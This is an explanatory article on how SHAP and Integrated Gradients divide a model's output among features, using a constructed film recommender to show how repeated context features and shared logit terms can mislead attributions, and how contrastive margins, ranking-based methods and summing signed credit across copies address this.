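# How SHAP and Integrated Gradients can mislead when input features are repeated or unusually structured

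## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute

SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) explain a single output of a machine-learning model, most often a neural network. Each method takes one number the model produces, such as the score for a loan application, and divides it among the model's inputs, giving each a share of the credit or blame. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. People use both methods to find a network's faults and decide how far to trust it. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, to show which parts of a photograph contributed to the grade.

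The shares of credit that SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign to inputs can mislead when a network receives the same information more than once. Some networks choose between options by processing each one in turn alongside a description of the situation, so the input repeats that description for every option. On such a network, both methods can give the situation nearly all the credit and the option's own description almost none, even when the situation has no effect on which option is chosen.

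### Features, logits and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. It has many weights, which are set during training. A feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, an applicant's income, or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. An attribution is the amount of an output that a method credits to a feature.

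A network that chooses among options, or sorts inputs into classes, first computes a raw score for each one. These raw scores are its logits, and they can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + … + exp(sₖ))

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It turns logits of 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and it does the same for logits of 102 and 101, because the extra factor of exp(100) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

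An attribution method divides a single output number among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the logit of one class. The class probability could be used instead, but its attributions would generally differ from those of the logit.

The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. A neural network's gradients take little computation, because backpropagation, the standard training procedure, already computes slopes by working from the output back through the layers.

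In a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the slopes are the weights, and the product wᵢxᵢ is a natural attribution for feature i. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this product implicitly compares the feature's actual value with an alternative value of zero. The alternative value comes from the baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures an attribution. IG and SHAP both need a baseline, and changing it can change the result a good deal.

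### Saturation, and the formula for Integrated Gradients

The obvious way to carry the linear recipe over to a neural network is to multiply each feature by its slope at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a one-feature network why this fails. Their network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and from there on it stays at 1. Take the input x = 2 and the baseline x = 0. Moving from baseline to input raised the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature there is, so x must have been responsible. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, and slope times input gives x an attribution of zero.

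This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so the function is flat and the local slope no longer reflects the feature's contribution. The flaw occurs in practice as well as in toy functions. Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients on image networks tended to highlight irrelevant parts of the picture.

IG repairs the flaw by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

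IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The factor in front is the change in feature i between them. For the saturating network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line (x from 0 to 1) and 0 on the second half (x from 1 to 2). The average slope is therefore 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

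Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Five points on this line, ending at the input, give an attribution of 0.8 because only two fall on the sloping part. With 101 points, the attribution is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding up the attributions, comparing the total with the change in the output, and using more points if the two differ.

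### Shapley values

SHAP builds on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the game theory problem of dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up to work. One employee may add a lot of profit when a certain colleague is in and none when that colleague is away, so there is no single figure for how much that employee adds.

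Shapley's answer is an average. Put the players in a random order, let them join one at a time, and note how much the payoff rises as each one joins. That rise is the player's marginal contribution in that order. A player's Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all possible orders. With n players, and v(S) for the payoff when only the players in the set S are present, the formula is

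φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain player i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the order is random.

SHAP applies this to a network by treating the features as players and the network's output as the payoff. The calculation involves leaving some features out, but a network needs a value for every input, so each absent feature must be replaced with something. The simplest choice is the feature's baseline value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this version Baseline Shapley. Other versions draw replacement values from data, either independently of the features that are present (interventional SHAP) or from their distribution given those features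 (conditional SHAP).

The product f = c × o illustrates both methods, with c = o = 1 at the input and both features 0 at the baseline. The output is 1 at the input and 0 whenever either feature is 0. For SHAP, whichever feature joins first adds nothing and the other then adds 1, so each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders. For IG, the slope with respect to c is o. At a fraction α of the way along the line from baseline to input, both features equal α, so the average slope for c is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance c moves, which is 1, gives c an attribution of 1/2, and the same calculation gives o 1/2. Sarpong and Commey also work through this function, and note that IG would give o the whole attribution if the baseline already had c at 1.

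The effect here needs both features, and the attributions split it equally between them. So c gets 1/2 even though it produces nothing by itself.

The two methods agree on products of this kind, however many different features are multiplied together, because each splits the product equally among its factors when the baseline is zero. On other functions they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 with a baseline of zeros. Along IG's straight path from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller number, so the function has a slope only in x1, and IG gives x1 the full credit of 1. The Shapley calculation raises one feature at a time to its final value. The minimum stays at 0 until both are raised, and each feature gets 1/2. They thought it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other." The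 difference can also be smaller. For the cube of x1 + x2 at x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions of 180 and 36 under IG, and 170 and 46 under Baseline Shapley.

Both results come from the same idea, applied with steps of different sizes. Sundararajan and Najmi describe dividing each feature's move from baseline to input into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player. Taking all the steps in a random order moves the features roughly in parallel, and as the steps shrink, the path approaches the straight line that IG follows. For a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps then approaches that feature's IG attribution. Economists had developed this continuous version decades earlier for sharing costs, under the name Aumann–Shapley.

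### Rules that both methods obey

The case for IG and SHAP rests less on experiments than on rules, or axioms, that a fair division ought to satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues chose this route because they could not find an empirical test that separated a badly behaved attribution method from a badly behaved network. IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy these four:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
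- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.
- Unused features: a feature that the function does not depend on at all receives zero.

If f = c × o + 3c, a third feature u has no effect on the output. Suppose all three features equal 1 and the baseline is all zeros. By linearity, the two terms can be handled separately. The product contributes 1, which is split equally between c and o by symmetry. The term 3c depends only on c, so by completeness c receives all 3. The totals are 3.5 for c, 0.5 for o and 0 for u, which add up to 4, the change in the output.

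The same reasoning applies to every linear function. IG and Baseline Shapley both assign feature i, with weight wᵢ, the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives short proofs of three properties of IG. An unused feature has a slope of zero everywhere, so its integral is zero. Linearity holds because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. Completeness is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line, because adding up the small changes in the model's output from x′ to x gives the total change.

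Both founding papers also claimed that their method is the only one that satisfies certain properties, and later work found problems with both arguments. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that the original argument for IG has counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Lundberg and Lee argued that their three properties determine the Shapley value without a separate symmetry rule. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, a method that adds the features in one fixed order. It satisfies the three properties, but for x1 × x2 × x3 it gives all the credit to whichever feature comes last. They also pointed out that the Shapley value is unique only for a given game, and that there are many ways to turn a network into a game, which give very different attributions. Under conditional SHAP, for instance, a feature that the network ignores can receive credit because it is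 correlated with one that the network uses.

The axioms ensure that attributions are consistent for a given function and baseline, but none of them determines whether that function is the right one to explain.

### Which versions of SHAP use gradients

Unlike IG, SHAP does not inherently require gradients. The Shapley formula contains no derivative and needs only the model's output for different sets of present features, so it applies to a decision tree or a hand-written rule as well as to a neural network. Large inputs make estimation unavoidable, since n features form 2ⁿ sets, and whether a version of SHAP uses gradients depends on how it estimates the formula. The *API Reference* for the SHAP software library, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, lists more than half a dozen procedures, including exact enumeration, sampling over feature orders, and special algorithms for linear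 models and trees.

Kernel SHAP only queries the model. The documentation of SHAP describes it as a way to explain the output of any function: the user hands over the function and a background dataset, and the program calls the function again and again with some features replaced by their background values. If the background is a single row of zeros, an absent feature is a zero. The program then fits a linear model to the results, with one coefficient per feature, and gives a set of k out of n features the weight

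(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) × k × (n − k) )

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to be exact there and so secures completeness.

In the regression for f = c × o, the empty set fixes the intercept at 0, and the full set fixes the sum of the two coefficients at 1. Each of the two single-feature sets has weight 1/2 and an output of 0. The best fit therefore makes both coefficients as small as possible while they still sum to 1, so each is 1/2, as before. With many features, the program samples sets instead of trying them all. By default, it evaluates the model about 2,048 times plus twice the number of features. Since version 0.47.0, it also selects the top ten features for the final fit by default, which matters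 when an input has hundreds.

Deep SHAP uses the network's internal activations. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit's activation at the input with its activation at a reference input. DeepLIFT divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, then passes these multipliers backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation passes gradients. Lundberg and Lee redefined the multipliers in terms of Shapley values for each small component of the network. The SHAP library's version averages the result over a set of background inputs, and its documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000.

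This is fast, but combining the Shapley values of a network's components does not always give the Shapley values of the whole network. For example, let f = ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 2), with both features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, of which x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 2, while the output rises by 1. The multiplier across the ReLU is therefore 1/3, so Deep SHAP attributes 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature alone raises the output above zero. IG gives the same attributions as Deep SHAP on this function. Sundararajan and Najmi found that Deep SHAP can also give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. Their example is the product of three features, all equal to 1. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then multiplies the result by x3, Deep SHAP gives x1 and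 x2 1/4 each and x3 1/2. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2 instead. The Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases.

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, uses ordinary gradients and averages IG over many baselines. It repeatedly picks a random baseline from the background data and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the feature's difference from the baseline, and averages the results. *GradientShap* in Captum, another widely used library, also adds random noise to the input. As *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) explains, completeness now means that the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines.

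With only one baseline and no added noise, GradientSHAP is the same as IG. On min(x1, x2), it would therefore give IG's answer and not the Shapley value. SHAP's documentation describes IG values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents averaging over baselines as a way to bring them closer. When a study reports "SHAP values" for a neural network, readers therefore need to find out which procedure produced them before comparing them with anything else.

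### A constructed network with two options

A small constructed network lets us work through the problem with repeated features by hand. In this example, a program recommends one of two films for the evening. A context feature, c, describes the situation and is the same for both films. It is 1 if the user has the evening free. An option feature, o, describes one film and can differ between them. It is 1 if the film has an actor the user likes.

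The network scores each film with the same formula, nine times the context feature plus the option feature. To do so it needs the context next to each film, so the input has four positions, (c1, o1, c2, o2), and the two logits are

s1 = 9c1 + o1

s2 = 9c2 + o2

The input positions c1 and c2 are copies, meaning they hold the same value in every input the program receives in use. The formulas still return logits for any four numbers, including combinations with c1 = 1 and c2 = 0 that no user could produce.

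In the case we explain, the user has the evening free and only the first film has a favourite actor, so c1 = c2 = 1, o1 = 1 and o2 = 0. The constructed logits are s1 = 10 and s2 = 9, and softmax gives the first film a probability of 0.73 and the second 0.27. At the all-zeros baseline, both logits are 0 and each film has a probability of 1/2. Both logits are linear, so IG and Baseline Shapley give identical attributions for each logit. The copies c1 and c2 always change together, so changing whether the user's evening is free changes both logits by the same amount.

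## Explaining one option's score when the question is about the choice

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) points out that this number can differ from one input to the next, as long as it is the same for every class. It can therefore be any function of the context features. A term that depends only on the context appears in full in every option's logit, but it doesn't affect which option ranks highest or how probable that option is.

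SHAP and IG must still account for such a term when explaining a single logit, because completeness requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in that logit.

### The constructed network with its context entered once

In the constructed film recommender, the shared term is 9c. Suppose for now that the program enters the context at a single position that feeds both formulas, so that c1 = c2 = c (separate copies bring a further complication). The constructed logits are then s1 = 9c + o1 and s2 = 9c + o2. For the same user and films as before, c = 1, o1 = 1 and o2 = 0, and the baseline is all zeros. IG and Baseline Shapley agree on all four possible targets:

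| Target in the constructed network | c | o1 | o2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first film, s1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Logit of the second film, s2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Margin, s1 − s2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of the first film | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

The context gets nine tenths of the credit for the first film's logit but none for the margin between the two logits, which is o1 − o2 because the 9c terms cancel. The probability of the first film is 1 / (1 + exp(−(o1 − o2))), which is 0.73 whatever the value of c. The favourite actor accounts for the whole rise of 0.23 from the baseline probability of 0.50.

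All four rows are correct. The first film's constructed logit would drop from 10 to 1 if the user were busy, so the top row describes that logit accurately. It misleads only readers who take it as the reason the program chose the first film over the second.

The choice of 9 also doesn't affect the predictions. Replacing it with 0, 900 or −9 in both constructed formulas changes the context's attribution for s1 to that number but leaves every probability the same. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes the same effect in heatmaps for image classifiers, where adding a constant to one feature's weights for all classes makes that feature look more important without changing any probability.

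IG and Baseline Shapley can attribute the margin s1 − s2 without modification. Both methods are linear, so the margin's attributions are those of s1 minus those of s2, as long as both scores use the same baseline. An attribution of a difference between options is called contrastive.

### Context that deserves its credit

A contrastive target can still give the context a nonzero attribution. Suppose that a favourite actor matters only when the user has the evening free, so that the logits become s1 = c × o1 and s2 = c × o2. The margin is now c(o1 − o2), which equals 1 at the input. If c were 0, the margin would be 0 and each film would have a probability of 1/2, so the context does affect the choice. Since o2 stays at 0, the margin reduces to c × o1, and both IG and Baseline Shapley attribute 1/2 to c and 1/2 to o1.

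With both effects present, the constructed logits are sᵢ = 9c + c × oᵢ. Attributing s1 gives the context 9.5 and the favourite actor 0.5, while attributing the margin gives each of them 0.5. The subtraction removes the 9, which does not affect the choice, and keeps the part of the context's influence that does.

The context can also receive credit when a network has different weights for each option, as ordinary classifiers do for each class. If one logit contained 9c and the other 7c, the margin would contain 2c, because an effect cancels only when it is equal across the options.

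### Image classifiers with the same predictions and different explanations

Gairola and colleagues showed how much this freedom matters in image classifiers. They froze networks that already turned photographs into lists of features and trained only a final layer, or probe, to turn those features into class logits. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits for a photograph by the same amount, so infinitely many linear probes make identical predictions and have identical training loss.

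They built two such probes and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain the same class in each. LRP passes a logit backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The test pictures were grids of photographs from different classes, and the score was the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. One probe scored 65.7 per cent and the other 11.9 per cent.

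Their remedy was to train the probe with binary cross-entropy instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalizes the probe for raising the logits of wrong classes. LRP's score rose from 52 to 92 per cent with features from a network trained by DINO, a method that needs no labels, and from 19 to 51 per cent with features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. IG's scores also improved.

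These gains fit the idea that shared shifts were spoiling the explanations, which Gairola and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The gains do not prove it, because the two losses also differ in other ways. Retraining the probe also produces a different network, so it does not help someone who has to explain the one already in use.

### Subtracting the other classes

Contrastive attribution works without changing the network. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) is an early example. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra when the class was "zebra".

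Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove what the subtraction achieves. They use a kind of heatmap whose values, added up over the picture, equal the logit of one class. Adding any map at all to the heatmaps of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the heatmap for a single class can point almost anywhere without a change in the prediction. Differences between heatmaps do not have this freedom. If D(k, j) is the sum over the picture of class k's heatmap minus class j's, then D(k, j) is the margin between the two classes, and the probability of class k is

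pₖ = 1 / Σ exp(−D(k, j))

where the sum runs over all classes j, including k itself. In the constructed recommender, the first film's differences are 0 with itself and 1 with the second film, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is again 0.73.

Setpal and Liu then used these difference maps in training, with a loss that penalises contributions from the background of a photograph. They tested it on Waterbirds, whose training photographs always show water birds by water and land birds on land. The background's share of the map fell from 46 to 13 per cent, and accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings rose from 42 to 73 per cent. But Waterbirds has only two classes, and they note that a two-class network with a single logit is already contrastive, because that logit is the margin. The improvement is therefore evidence for the new loss but little evidence about subtraction. On ImageNet, which has a thousand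 classes, accuracy on photographs with replaced backgrounds rose only from 74.8 to 75.8 per cent.

With more than two classes, something has to play the part of the other option. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed a weighted average of all the others. The weight αⱼ of class j is the probability that softmax would give it if the class being explained, t, were not available. For slopes, this is the same as explaining the probability of class t, apart from a scaling factor:

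∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × ( ∂sₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ αⱼ ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ )

An explanation of a probability is thus already contrastive, and it gives the most weight to the likeliest rivals.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. On nine image networks, they changed the pixels slightly in the direction that each explanation indicated. Following the slopes of the logit mainly raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. They then tested a network that identifies 200 species of bird, using photographs on which the second-placed species had a probability above 0.1. In each photograph, they blurred everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as favouring that species. This raised its share of the top two species' combined probability from 0.29 to 0.46 with the ordinary heatmap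 and to 0.76 with the contrastive one.

Eriksson and colleagues found this outcome unsurprising, because the test measures probability and the contrastive heatmap is derived from it. They also found that the two heatmaps highlighted much the same supporting regions when one species was far ahead of the rest, because the rivals' attributions largely cancelled each other. This similarity would not occur in the constructed recommender, because the weights αⱼ always add up to 1, so the subtraction removes the shared 9 in full however confident the network is.

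IG can also explain a margin directly. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) did this in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, using concepts as the features, which are patterns in a network's activations just before the logits. They split each concept's score into the concept's effect on the target's logit and its effect on the rival's. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. For this pair, several concepts had large effects on both logits that partly cancelled, as general evidence for a hound should. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the two concepts with the highest contrastive ranking shifted the margin more than deleting two at random.

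Reporting both parts of a margin score is a good habit because it distinguishes the context's zero in the constructed network, which is 9 − 9, from the zero of a feature that neither formula used, which would be 0 − 0.

### Margin or probability

A shared term changes neither the margin nor the probability, but the two measure other effects on different scales. With two options, a feature that raises the margin from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) in the formula for slopes also shrinks as the probability approaches 1, from 0.20 at the constructed probability of 0.73 to about 0.001 at 0.999.

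For this reason, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for finding which components of a language model matter, explains logits rather than probabilities. As a result, it misses components that work by suppressing an answer.

IG is less exposed to the problem because it adds up slopes along the whole path from the baseline, where the probability is usually far from 1. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of IG that takes a different path to the input, uses the probability as its target. Switching to the logit lowered its evaluation score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. However, the evaluation inserts and deletes pixels in order of their attribution, and such tests usually track the class probability, which favours methods that target it. The comparison also doesn't show whether a margin would have done as well.

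### One word against another

A language model picks each word from tens of thousands, and much of the evidence in a prompt supports many of them at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to credit "from", which helps explain why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying". When Yin and Neubig explained the difference between the model's scores for those two words, the credit went to "dog", and when they compared "barking" with "walking", it went to "stop".

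They tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the earlier words by attribution and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, so a perfect method would score 1. On GPT-2, multiplying each slope by the input scored 0.58, no better than random attributions, and the contrastive version scored 0.64. Erasing one word at a time scored 0.61, and its contrastive version scored 0.65.

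Ten graduate students also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had produced. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 per cent with slopes times inputs and 65.6 per cent with the contrastive version. The benefit is small. Contrastive explanations also had no clear advantage in finding the deciding word for grammatical choices that GPT-2 got wrong. Yin and Neubig did not test SHAP or IG, but their example shows that shared evidence can dominate an explanation even when nothing in the prompt is repeated.

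### Explaining a ranking

Search engines and recommenders often score each item separately and then sort them by score, as the constructed recommender does with its two films. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) distinguishes pointwise attribution, which explains one item's score, from listwise attribution, which explains the order. Its method replaces the absent features with the same background values in every item and sorts the items again. It then measures how similar the new order is to the original using Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of items. The Shapley formula divides that similarity, as the payoff, among the features.

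RankingSHAP was tested on an invented hiring program that ranks job candidates. The program adds up scores for skills, experience and grades, and in most cases multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job's requirements. In one test, every candidate met the requirements, so meeting them was effectively a context feature, with the same value for every option. Pointwise SHAP still gave this feature a lot of credit, while RankingSHAP gave it almost none.

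This example also shows that a question about "the choice" can be about the order of the candidates or about the gaps between their scores. If none of these candidates met the requirements, their order would be the same but the gaps would shrink to a tenth. An attribution of the gap between two candidates would therefore give the requirements some credit, and an attribution of the order would give them none. When scores are logits, the gaps determine the probabilities, so attributing the gap suits a question about how probable an option is, while attributing the order suits a question about which option comes first.

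Heuss and colleagues also compared the methods on two public collections of search results. On the larger one, with 136 features per document, pointwise SHAP misplaced the three most important features by about 24 ranks on average, and RankingSHAP by less than one. However, their reference ranking of the features was a more precise calculation of listwise importance. The test therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates listwise importance well and that pointwise attribution is a poor substitute for it, but not that the order of the documents was the right thing to explain.

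In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) use a different payoff, NDCG, which is a standard measure of ranking quality that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. They argue that RankingSHAP breaks basic Shapley axioms such as completeness, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits them. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference in payoffs, because RankingSHAP's attributions add up to a change in similarity and RankSHAP's add up to a change in quality.

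Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by summing the attributions of each document's words, sorting the documents by that sum, and checking the result against the ranker's order. For a ranker built on the language model BERT and lists of ten documents, the agreement was 0.59 for RankSHAP and 0.45 for RankingSHAP, where 1 is perfect. In a study where 30 participants used attributions to reorder five passages, the figures were closer, at 0.56 and 0.52. RankSHAP also requires a relevance rating for each document. When no human ratings exist, it can use the ranker's own scores instead, but then it explains quality only as measured by those scores.

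### Choosing what to compare with

A contrastive explanation needs an option to compare against, and the result can depend heavily on which one is used. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a hiring decision. A relevant degree may explain why a firm hired someone instead of turning them down, but not why it hired them instead of another candidate with the same degree.

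Jacovi and colleagues found a similar dependence in a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Such networks often rely on word overlap, meaning that all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. They removed the information about overlap from the network's internal representation, kept only the direction that separates two chosen answers, and measured how far the probability of "follows" fell relative to the alternative. How important word overlap looked depended on the alternative. The relative probability fell by 0.433 when the alternative was "neither" but by only 0.006 when it was "contradicts".

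When there are more than two options, we have to choose which alternative to use for comparison. The runner-up is the natural choice for explaining why an option won, and the correct answer for explaining a mistake. Comparing an option with the plain average of all the alternatives removes any term that every logit shares, but it removes little of the evidence shared with one close rival. With 200 bird species, that rival makes up only 1/199 of the average, and Eriksson and colleagues found that heatmaps made this way looked almost the same as ordinary ones.

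## How credit is divided among copies of an input

The margin calculations for the constructed film recommender have so far merged its two copies of the context, c1 and c2, into one feature. With the copies kept separate, the constructed margin is

s1 − s2 = 9c1 + o1 − 9c2 − o2

This function is linear, so IG and Baseline Shapley both give each feature its weight times its difference from the baseline. For the same user and films as before (c1 = c2 = o1 = 1, o2 = 0) and a baseline of zeros, the results are:

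| Constructed margin, s1 − s2 | c1 | c2 | o1 | o2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +9 | −9 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

Every attribution here is correct for the formula. Raising c1 alone from 0 to 1 would raise the constructed margin by 9, and raising c2 alone would lower it by 9. But the copies always change together, so a free evening does not change the margin. The signed total for the context, 9 − 9 = 0, reflects this lack of effect and matches the zero that the context received when it had only one position.

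### Adding up with and without signs

Importance charts usually drop the signs of the attributions. The SHAP library's standard bar chart, for example, ranks features by their average absolute attribution. In the constructed margin, the two context copies account for 18 of the absolute total of 19, or 95 per cent. The favourite actor accounts for only the other 5 per cent, even though it produced the whole margin.

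The 95 per cent also depends on the weight the constructed formulas give the context, which has no effect on the predictions. With a positive weight w instead of 9, the context's share of the absolute total would be 2w / (2w + 1), which is 67 per cent for w = 1 and 99 per cent for w = 90. Comparing the first film with more films doesn't reduce the effect either. If the target is the first film's logit minus the average logit of all the others, the first copy gets +9 and the other copies share −9, so the absolute values of all the copies still add up to 18.

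An analyst charting many inputs can avoid this error by adding the signed attributions of the copies within each input, then taking the absolute value of the sum, then averaging over inputs. In the constructed recommender, this gives the context zero for every user. Averaging the signed values over users before taking the absolute value would be a different mistake. In the variant where a favourite actor matters only on a free evening, the context gets +0.5 if only the first film has the actor and −0.5 if only the second does. These values could average to zero even though the context affects the choice in both cases.

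Some methods rely on the opposite assumption, that a copy receives almost no credit. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) rates how much a new data set would add to an existing one. It retrains a model with the new features, averages their mean absolute Shapley values, and divides the result by the highest such value of any feature. The score is supposed to approach zero when the new features duplicate old ones, and it does if the model ignores the duplicates. But if the model uses an old feature and its copy in the same way, the two receive equal credit by symmetry. If no other feature receives more, the copy gets the maximum score of 1 even though it adds no information.

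The Shapley value is meant to give interchangeable players equal credit, even when any one of them is dispensable. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about games whose players are whole models, where two identical models each get half the credit although either could be removed without loss. *MinShap* (2026) extends the point to features that are not exact copies. If X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 directly affects the outcome, then X1 adds no information once the others are known, but its Shapley value is still positive.

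*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added redundant versions of existing features to a malware detector built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. About half of the SHAP credit moved from the original features to the redundant ones, while accuracy stayed the same. Adding the credit of each original feature to that of its redundant versions would undo a simple transfer of this kind.

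### Three ways of combining the copies

Signed totals are correct for the constructed margin because its formula only adds and subtracts features. But when copies interact with each other or with an option feature, the number of copies can change the total.

Take k copies of a context feature and one option feature o. All of them equal 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Consider three constructed functions, each of which combines the copies into one number and multiplies it by o:

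- Product: c1 × c2 × … × cₖ × o
- Mean: ((c1 + c2 + … + cₖ) / k) × o
- Maximum: max(c1, c2, …, cₖ) × o

If the features can only be 0 or 1, these functions are indistinguishable in use. Whenever the copies agree, each function returns 1 if the context and the option feature are both 1, and 0 otherwise. But the share of the output that goes to o differs:

| How the constructed function combines the copies | SHAP, copies separate | SHAP, copies grouped | IG |
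|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 | 1/(k + 1) |
| Mean | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximum | k/(k + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The context gets the rest of the credit in each case. In the middle column, all the copies are treated as one player, so there are two players, the copies and the context. The output requires both, so each gets half the credit.

When the copies are separate, both methods split the product equally among its k + 1 factors. With nine copies, the option feature's share is therefore 0.1 and the context's is 0.9.

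The mean is a sum of k products, (cⱼ × o)/k, and both methods split the credit for each product equally between cⱼ and o. The option feature, o, therefore gets half of the total credit for any k.

For the maximum, adding o raises the output to 1 if at least one copy is already present, so o gets no credit only when it comes first. With nine copies, o gets 0.9, and the copies share the remaining 0.1, or about 0.011 each. Under IG, the slope with respect to o at a fraction α of the way along the line is α, which averages 1/2.

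All the copies are tied for the maximum at every point on IG's line, so the slope with respect to any one of them is undefined there. Software settles ties by a convention, such as giving the whole slope to one copy or dividing it equally. Under either convention, o gets 1/2 and the copies get 1/2 in total, but the split among the copies is arbitrary.

Repeating the context can therefore raise its share of the credit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Under SHAP with nine separate copies, the context's share is 0.9 for the product, 0.1 for the maximum and 0.5 for the mean. The product needs every copy, so each gets the same credit as o, whereas the maximum needs only one, so any single copy rarely changes the result.

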